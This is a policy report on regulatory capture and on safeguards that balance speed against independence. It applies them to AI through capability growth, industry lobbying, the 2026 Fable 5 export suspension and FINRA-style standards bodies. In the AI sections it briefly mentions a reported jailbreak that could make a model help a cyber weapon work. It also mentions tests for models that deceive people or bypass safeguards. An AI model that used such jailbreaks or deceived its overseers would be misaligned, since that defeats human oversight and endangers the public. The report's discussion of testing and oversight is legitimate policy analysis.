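Notice and comment is a slower form of openness. The legal scholar Steven Croley argues that it helps weaker groups most, because companies and members of Congress have other ways to find out what an agency is doing. That is a good reason to keep it for permanent rules, despite the delay.

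### A seat for public-interest groups

Regulators often get more done by cooperating with companies. An inspector may overlook a technical breach if the company fixes the underlying danger, which is quicker than going to court. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that the relationships behind this cooperation also make capture easier. The usual remedies, such as rotating officials or limiting their discretion, reduce both cooperation and capture. *Tripartism* proposes giving a public-interest group power in the relationship, so that officials can stay flexible while the group watches them.

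Their model leads to the surprising conclusion that some capture is desirable. Suppose a company and an agency each gain 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both fight. If only one fights, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Let α be the weight that the agency gives to the company's gains, and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own. Cracking down on a cooperative company raises the agency's gain by 1 and costs the company 3, so the agency values it at

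(1 − α) − 3α = 1 − 4α

Punishing a company that evades the rules raises the agency's gain by 2 and costs the company 2, so the agency values that at

2(1 − α) − 2α = 2 − 4α

With these invented payoffs, an agency with α below ¼ is tempted to be harsh even with cooperative companies, and one with α above ½ does not punish evaders. An agency with α between ¼ and ½ leaves cooperative companies alone and punishes evaders. A little sympathy for the industry therefore helps everyone, and the group's task is to keep that sympathy from growing too large.

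Somebody has to choose the group, and the chosen group could become too close to the industry or neglect people who aren't its members. Ayres and Braithwaite mention proposals to let voters decide through party platforms, or to give citizens vouchers to assign to groups. They also think the threat of participation can be enough. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It asked for drafts and minutes from some others so it could step in if something looked wrong.

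Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that their case underestimates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Adding a third party also lengthens negotiations, although a group that has agreed to a settlement is less likely to sue over it. The right to see documents and object would probably provide much of the benefit with less delay than a right to block an agreement.

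### Consumer advocates

Consumer advocates have a better record than any other group that opposes industry before regulators. They are independent offices with the money and legal authority to represent customers when a state commission sets utility prices. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) count 31 US states that created such an office in the 25 years after 1970.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) compared electricity price reviews in states with and without consumer advocates. Commissions in states with advocates allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower, which cut the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent. Households also paid less relative to other customers. The study controlled for differences between states, but states choose whether to have an advocate,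 so the advocates may not have caused these effects. A lower return isn't always better for the public, since it can discourage investment.

Utilities also went through fewer reviews in states with advocates, perhaps because they postponed requests to raise prices. An advocate's questions can lengthen a hearing, but if utilities file fewer weak requests, the commission may save time overall.

Advocates also need secure funding. Some rely on state budgets and others on a fee on utility bills, according to NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022), while non-profit advocates may also use donations or membership dues. A fee on bills directly addresses the problem Stigler identified, because it spreads the cost over all customers, who would otherwise have little reason to organise. Canada's energy regulator instead gives grants to individuals and non-profits so they can prepare evidence for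 hearings.

The model is harder to copy where people's interests are less clear. Most electricity customers want lower bills, but users of a new technology may disagree about how much risk to accept. Moss and Carpenter report that the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz thinks such programmes work best when consumer representatives share a clear purpose and combine expertise with public legitimacy.

### Internal critics and an outside watchdog

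An agency can also employ its own critics. *Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) uses its title term for people or offices that have privileged access to a regulator but keep some independence in their budget, staffing or priorities. Their job is to study the regulator's work and report its faults. In finance, they include ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers. They can persuade the regulator but can't block its decisions, so they add little delay.

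Contrarians challenge the outlook that regulators share, which most other safeguards don't address. David Beim's report on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that staff were afraid to speak up, but the report came only after the financial crisis. A permanent critic might have heard the same complaints earlier. McDonnell and Schwarcz claim only that contrarians can "modestly" reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt. That seems right, because an agency can ignore a critic who has no power over it.

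In *Guardians of Finance*, Barth, Caprio and Levine (2012) propose a stronger critic outside the agencies, called the Sentinel. Its only power would be to demand information about financial regulation and evaluate it from the public's point of view. They argue that the public and its elected officials now have almost no way to get an impartial assessment of how well regulators are doing. The Sentinel wouldn't approve or reject anything, so regulators could act as quickly as before.

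Levine had presented the idea at a conference of central bankers in 2010, where two experienced officials objected. Davies doubted that experts could determine the public interest, since many people had thought subprime mortgages served it by helping poor families buy homes. He also doubted that politicians would fund a body that paid above the normal public scale and barely answered to them. In her published comments (2010), Gill Marcus, governor of South Africa's central bank, argued that a new body would be just as prone to collective optimism as the existing ones. She asked whether the real problem had been that regulators and governments didn't use the powers they already had.

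Davies suggested a body funded by a charitable foundation instead of the Sentinel, or more use of internal audits. The FSA had published embarrassing audits of its own work on the insurer Equitable Life and the bank Northern Rock, and these led it to change its practices. But a private body would lack the only power the Sentinel would have, which is to compel others to hand over data.

A public warning can also fail. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wanted to regulate privately traded derivatives. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC opposed her and prevailed. Davies thinks Born had by far the stronger argument. She ran an agency with real powers and still lost, so a Sentinel that could only publish reports might have struggled too, though it would have had the advantage of data to support its case.

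### Dividing the work

Born's warning also supports having overlapping agencies, since a single financial regulator might never have made it in public. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a theoretical reason to divide regulation. When each agency holds only part of the information, each has less discretion to favour a company, and colluding with them all costs the company more.

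The political scientist Nolan McCarty's work, as Moss and Carpenter explain, gives a reason not to divide regulation between two agencies. In a complex field, the regulator's main problem may be a lack of expertise, and splitting scarce experts could leave both agencies weaker and more dependent on the industry.

American financial regulation gives McCarty's objection some support. Davies describes relations between the SEC and the CFTC as dysfunctional for decades and says that no other country divides the regulation of securities and derivatives in this way. The Federal Reserve also didn't want to supervise the five big investment banks as whole groups, so the SEC reluctantly did, and three of them effectively failed.

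Two reviews catch more dangers than one only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two agencies notices 70 per cent of dangerous products. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9 per cent, but if they share the same assumptions, they may still miss nearly 30 per cent. If both must approve, the company waits for the slower one. A backup agency that can step in when the first fails to act would preserve some of the protection with less delay.

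A narrower division separates the body that sets a standard from the one that tests products against it. This guards against officials' reluctance to find fault with their own work and against conflicting aims within one agency. The usual example is the US Minerals Management Service, which both collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety. The Interior Department broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that voters and legislators had pushed it towards the industry by giving it aims that were hard to reconcile. Separation can help with such conflicts even where nobody has captured the agency.

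Keeping testing and standard-setting in separate bodies can delay new standards, because testers often discover a danger before anyone has written a standard for it. Revisions will be slow if the two bodies communicate only through formal reports. Letting them share data freely while separate managers make the decisions should avoid most of the delay.

### Sunset dates

A sunset date makes a rule or law expire unless somebody renews it. This guards against rules that protect established companies long after the reason for them has gone. It also forces revision, which is valuable when technology changes quickly.

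A sunset clause helps whoever gains when the rule lapses. If a safety rule expires in three years, companies that dislike it need only delay its replacement, and legislative gridlock helps them. If an exemption for companies expires, they have to justify it again. Sunset dates are therefore safer for exemptions, waivers and emergency powers than for the basic duties of a safety law. An expiry date can also give the industry another chance to bargain, as it does with the FDA's fees.

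A compulsory review avoids this problem if the rule stays in force until the agency replaces it. According to Moss and Carpenter, the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that repeated reviews make capture harder, because a company that has weakened a rule must win again each time. Livermore and Revesz also want the White House to review agencies' failures to act. That would address the less visible kind of capture, where an agency does nothing, but it would give officials more paperwork.

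### Comparing speed and protection

In-house technical capacity is the safeguard most likely to improve both speed and independence. Competitive pay helps maintain it, a levy tied to workload can fund it, and a power to compel data gives staff the information they need to check claims. None of these measures adds an approval step, but they require money and several years of preparation. A government that waits for an emergency to start hiring will have to rely on borrowed experts.

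Meeting logs, internal contrarians and an outside watchdog also add little delay, because critics can see and comment on a decision but can't veto it. But officials can ignore these critics. Funded advocates have more effect because they take part in the proceedings, where they can challenge a company's evidence.

| Safeguard | Main route it blocks | Strength of evidence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
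| Cooling-off period | Revolving door | Moderate for less leniency, weak for lasting public benefit | No added step, but may cost expertise |
| Higher specialist pay | Revolving door | Weak | Faster if staff stay |
| Secondment with recusal | Information dependence | Weak | Faster at first |
| Appropriations | Industry control of the budget | Weak | Slower if budgets lag |
| Fixed levy tied to workload | Bargaining over the budget | Weak | Faster hiring |
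| Power to compel data | Information dependence | Mostly theory | Usually faster |
| In-house testing and expertise | Information dependence | Moderate | Slow to build, then faster |
| Published meeting logs | Private lobbying | Weak | Almost no cost |
| Notice and comment | Private lobbying | Mixed | Months or years slower |
| Seat for public-interest groups | Private deals | Theory only | Slower negotiations |
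| Funded consumer advocates | Industry's better organisation | Fairly strong for utility prices | Longer hearings, perhaps fewer of them |
| Internal contrarians | Shared outlook | Weak | Little cost |
| Outside watchdog without a veto | Regulators' control of information about themselves | Untested | Little cost |
| Separate standard-setter and tester | Conflicting aims | Weak | Some delay in handovers |
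| Overlapping agencies | Capture of a single agency | Mixed | Slower if both must approve |
| Sunset dates | Outdated protection for companies | Weak | Forces revision, but rules may lapse |

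## Why is AI a hard case for both speed and independence?

The safeguards that best combine speed with independence, such as an agency's own testing staff, take years to build. Regulators have less time to build them for AI than they had for finance or medicine, and a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge regulators would need.

### How far a rule can fall behind

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

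2^(t/3.6)

The average rule in GAO's sample took just over four years, which is about 13 doublings. New statutes can also build in delays. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would take effect only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem.

| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
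| Public comment period | 1 to 3 months | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
| Average SEC rule in GAO's sample | 1.3 years | 4.3 | 20 times |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| Average rule in GAO's sample | 4 years | 13 | About 10,000 times |

Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and the 13 more doublings in the last row would take them to tasks that need a century of one person's full-time work. That row is not a forecast, because the trend may slow, or the measure may lose its meaning, long before then. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't twice as dangerous. But the rows for the SEC and the SAFE AI Act depend only on the trend lasting another year and a half, which would be enough to make a rule outdated on the day it takes effect.

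Shortening the comment period would not help much, because the period lasts less than one doubling and most of the delay comes before an agency publishes a draft.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

A rule on AI has to define which models it covers, often with a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train the model. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold where it thinks models become dangerous, and that better methods then cut the computation needed for the same performance by half each year. After four years, a developer can build an equally capable model with one-sixteenth of the computation, and the rule won't cover it.

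A limit on performance has the opposite problem, because it can cover too many models as they improve. In March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour, a rule for models with an eight-hour horizon would have covered no model on the market. Today it would cover models in everyday use, and a small regulator might spend its time on those while newer ones waited.

One expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that companies had also lobbied to raise the computation threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024).

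One remedy is to let an agency change the threshold without a new statute. In the drift example, faster change strengthened the case for delegating only if the agency's bias didn't grow just as fast. That condition may well fail for AI, because an agency that can't keep up with the technology has to ask the companies where to set the new threshold.

### Expertise

Ordinary federal salaries don't go much above the $172,400 that triggered the cooling-off rule in 2021. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. If the going rate were $1 million, paying 50 specialists that much would cost an agency about $41.5 million a year more than paying them $170,000 each. That is about 3 per cent of what the FDA spends from drug companies' fees. The government could afford it, but Congress would have to accept officials earning far more than its own members.

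Shares also make the revolving door more tempting than a salary does. An official who expects to join a company and receive shares in it stands to gain from anything that raises their value, including a lenient decision made years earlier.

Hiring is slow too. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames rigid ranking of candidates, interview quotas, and job protections that discourage agencies from hiring because staff are hard to dismiss. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has political reasons to want officials to be easier to fire. In Gailmard and Patty's model, job security gives officials a reason to become experts, and it also protects them from politicians who dislike their findings. Agencies can hire faster without giving up job security. Congress already lets them bypass some of the ranking rules through "direct-hire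 authority".

Many of the people an AI regulator would want to hire have worked for AI companies. When the US government set up an AI safety institute in the Commerce Department, it chose Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety. That was probably sensible, because few others had the experience. One of Wei's interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were also few credible experts without industry ties. Another expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by companies.

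Some politicians and their staff have already moved into the AI industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Neither case shows that anyone did a company favours while in office, and two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the revolving door was not yet a major issue in AI.

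### Information

A drug company must give the FDA trial data before it can sell a drug. No federal law requires an AI developer to submit a model for testing before release, so government testers mostly see what developers agree to show them. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the developer Anthropic let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups try to break its safeguards. The testers spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But a company that offers access voluntarily can also limit or withdraw it, and testers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

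Wei's interviewees described other ways companies control information. For example, OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and companies said little about their training data. A congressional staffer who wants to regulate a risk may have no way to find out how large it is.

Even with full access, testers would need reliable tests. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A regulator could therefore have the right to examine a model and still depend on its developer to explain the results.

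### Money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered were with industry.

The companies also spend on elections. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided technology regulation. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million. Anthropic has since funded a rival group that favours regulation, so the industry is divided, as were the companies that appeared before the FCC. Hashim and colleagues expect AI interests to spend far more on the 2028 presidential election than they did on the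 2026 midterms.

This is Stigler's route to capture. A future regulator with excellent staff would still depend on Congress for its powers and probably its budget.

### How experts thought companies used their influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

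| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power for university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
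| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

These counts show which channels the experts recognised, but they are weak evidence of how much each one changed policy. Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured US AI policy. They also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, which makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a clear statement of the public interest, very hard to meet.

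Most of them feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the outcome Stigler's theory would predict, in which companies use regulation to keep out competitors. One of the three thought the idea made no sense when training a model can cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps most competitors out.

Companies often set the agenda by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race. They also moved discussions towards technical details, which they knew more about than anyone else in the room. Some interviewees worried, too, that voluntary commitments, such as those companies made at the White House in 2023, could make a company's own practices the starting point for any later law.

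The interviews are almost three years old, and the interviewees' pessimism about Congress looks partly out of date. By December 2026, Congress had before it three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and none of them would override stronger state laws. The industry's influence hasn't kept strict bills from being introduced, though none of the three has become law.

### What the public comments add

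Only one of Wei's interviewees mentioned the information overload that Wagner described. This fits the low citation counts that Tran and colleagues found in businesses' comments. In AI, companies seem to gain more by withholding information than by sending too much.

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and their associations supply the legal ones. Looking only at businesses therefore understates how well documented the industry's case is.

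The study also found that about 56 per cent of commenters cited their own work at least once, but just 38 commenters, from every kind of organisation except government, produced more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses may be trying a form of information capture by introducing their own research. Their figures give that only limited support, because universities cited their own research far more often, in about 40 per cent of cases against 16 per cent for businesses. More worryingly, 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

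Preprints made up 42 per cent of the research that commenters cited. This is partly because the field moves quickly, and a regulator that waited for peer review would be working from old evidence. But officials then have to judge the quality of new research themselves, which again requires expertise they may not have.

### The orders of May and June 2026

The US executive branch has responded to AI's pace by acting without the usual procedure. In spring 2026, according to reports discussed by Lawfare, the White House prepared an executive order to help AI companies and government cybersecurity programmes share information about the risks of new models. It postponed the order in May and signed a revised one on 2 June. By then, the period for voluntary government review before a model's release had fallen from 90 days to 30.

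A shorter review delays a product less and may persuade more companies to take part, but it gives testers less time to follow up on doubts. The FDA studies suggest that doubts raised late in a review matter. The review was voluntary, so a company could in any case release a model before the testers had finished.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provided for a clearing house in which government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. It also gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. According to the official fact sheet, the order created no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, as The Blaze's otherwise critical *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) noted.

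Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

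According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without notice and comment. The Commerce Department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too. The decision thus seems to have started with evidence from a company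 that was also a major investor in Anthropic and supplied its computing power.

### The case for stopping first

If officials believed that foreign users could turn the model into a weapon, the cautious step was to stop access and settle the technical argument afterwards. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this argument persuasive. Simple arithmetic supports it. If a suspension would cost a company and its customers $500 million and prevent an attack costing $50 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of that attack is above 1 per cent. Nobody could have established in one evening whether the chance was that high, or completed a rulemaking in that time.

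But this argument justifies only a short suspension. Officials can learn more each day about whether the danger is real, so the case for continuing it without showing anyone else the evidence gets weaker.

In this case, the government disclosed very little about its decision. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security reported that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

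The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. But Anthropic's customers send questions to the company's computers and never receive the weights. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to this kind of remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein suggested that dangerous answers from a model might count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that the letter targeted the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers.

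The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, for example by serial number.

The most serious criticism concerns independence from politicians. Earlier in 2026, the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that the government acted out of hostility, since the jailbreak may have been as dangerous as Sacks said. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether a decision was based on safety or politics, and a company the president favours could also benefit from the lack of one.

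Commerce lifted the restrictions by 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode took 18 days and ended as informally as it began, with no rule setting out what would get other developers' models suspended or restored. Tech Policy Press contrasts policy made through this kind of enforcement with a public process in which the people affected can comment.

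### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the White House turned to voluntary agreements. President Trump issued another executive order and signed an accord in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Trump called it "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

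On 4 October Trump announced a task force to carry it out, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

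The SI Force isn't legally a regulator. Congress didn't create it, and the companies' promises to it are voluntary. Its influence comes from its members' offices, which let them open investigations, choose what the military buys and reach the president. Since the June letter, companies also know the government can suspend a model overnight. They may therefore treat the SI Force's requests as orders, even though no law requires them to.

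The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. At its first official meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It didn't discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

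On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

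The first deadlines fall about three months after the accord, which is less than one doubling time in METR's measure. An agency would probably still be drafting its proposal at that point. If the auditors find real problems, the arrangement will have produced information that no federal rule yet requires, and Congress could use it to write a better law.

The speed came partly from leaving the hard questions to the companies, which write the internal standards and hire the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks of the accord, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in strict requirements for auditors. The question is still fair, because an auditor that wants to keep a client has much the same incentive to be lenient as an official who wants a job at the company. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines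 priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation.

These arrangements can also disappear quickly. The January 2025 interim final rule on AI chips also put model weights under export control, but the Trump administration dropped it. A later president could drop the accord without repealing anything. A company deciding whether to spend several years building safety controls has little assurance that the government will still want them.

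Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach, although the June fact sheet denied this. If they are right, the United States already has a form of licensing for advanced AI, but without published criteria or a clear way to appeal. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and define a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company later circulated its own draft bill.

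## Can an industry-funded body be both quick and independent?

Congress could also let AI companies pay for their own regulator and help write its rules, with a government agency checking the results. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation. It could pay market salaries and avoid much of the federal rulemaking procedure, but it would give companies a formal role in regulating themselves. US stockbrokers have worked under this arrangement since the late 1930s.

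### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates brokers. A firm that sells securities to the public must generally join it, pay its fees and follow its rules. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms and about 630,000 people who work for them. Its staff examine firms and bring disciplinary cases, and members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to FINRA (2026), it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget, which reduces any temptation to fine firms just to pay its staff.

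FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) puts the board at 22 to 25 members. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten and public governors hold the rest. Some industry seats are reserved for small and mid-size firms, so the largest firms can't fill them all. Public governors cannot have a significant business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA can't bring an important new rule into force alone. It files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it seldom does.

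In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. FINRA was using a fast-track procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect immediately. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't expel a firm without prior government review. The court didn't rule on whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional.

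Blocking an AI model could be as drastic for a developer as expulsion is for a broker. A private AI regulator might therefore need a government agency's approval before stopping a release, which would delay its response in an emergency.

### FINRA's record

FINRA's public majority originated in a scandal. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The pattern kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense, and suggested that the dealers were colluding.

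In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police the market and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The SEC made the NASD accept 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public representation in its governance.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to undo part of this by letting industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Excluding the chief executive's seat, public governors would hold between 5 of 12 seats and 9 of 19. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight and a mostly public audit committee would remain.

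The sale ended the conflict of interest over Nasdaq, but brokers still fund FINRA and benefit from light enforcement. If Congress creates an AI body with a board like FINRA's, it should write the public-majority requirement into the statute so that the body can't ask its supervisor to remove the requirement.

Critics say FINRA is still too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label a firm "restricted" to warn investors about high-risk brokers. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had that power, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. PIABA (2026), an association of investors'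 lawyers, opposed FINRA proposals that would let arbitrators dismiss more claims before a hearing.

PIABA's members and SLCG's clients work on investors' claims, so they have reason to want a tougher FINRA. Bennett's criticism is more persuasive because he ran the department he was criticising.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found from FINRA's public records that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry. FINRA thus let known offenders keep working, but it also published the records that allowed customers and researchers to identify them.

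A government agency might not have done better. In 2012, supporters of a bill to extend self-regulation to investment advisers pointed out that the SEC, which oversees advisers directly, had examined only about 8 per cent of them the year before. The SEC and the self-regulatory bodies together had examined about 58 per cent of brokers. Industry fees seem to have paid for many more inspections, although the figures don't measure how thorough they were.

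### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a "Standards Body" for AI modelled on FINRA. AI companies would provide most of the money for its expensive staff and large-scale testing. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as "Frontier-class". Unlike a threshold based on computation, this would still cover a powerful model trained with little computation.

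Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before companies could offer it in the United States. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every quarter, roughly as often as METR's time horizon now doubles.

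The AI watchdog that Demis Hassabis proposed would first consult developers on its tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

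The essay sets no date or standard for making voluntary testing compulsory. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Without one, a company that disliked the tests could gain by disputing their reliability for as long as possible. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens.

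### Thomas's design

The most detailed plan is Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). His proposed body would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. The supervising government agency would update that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas doesn't want the body itself to control the threshold, because existing members could set it to suit themselves.

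Developers would elect the industry governors instead of each appointing one. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would give the industry a veto over the people meant to check it. On a board with ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate by withholding their votes. Over several rounds, this would probably favour people who had never made a developer uncomfortable. Consulting the industry would achieve much of what Thomas wants without giving it a veto.

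FINRA's elections are also harder to control than an AI body's would be. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single broker can easily control the result. If six AI developers elected the industry governors, an alliance of four would have two-thirds of the votes, and some developers own shares in others.

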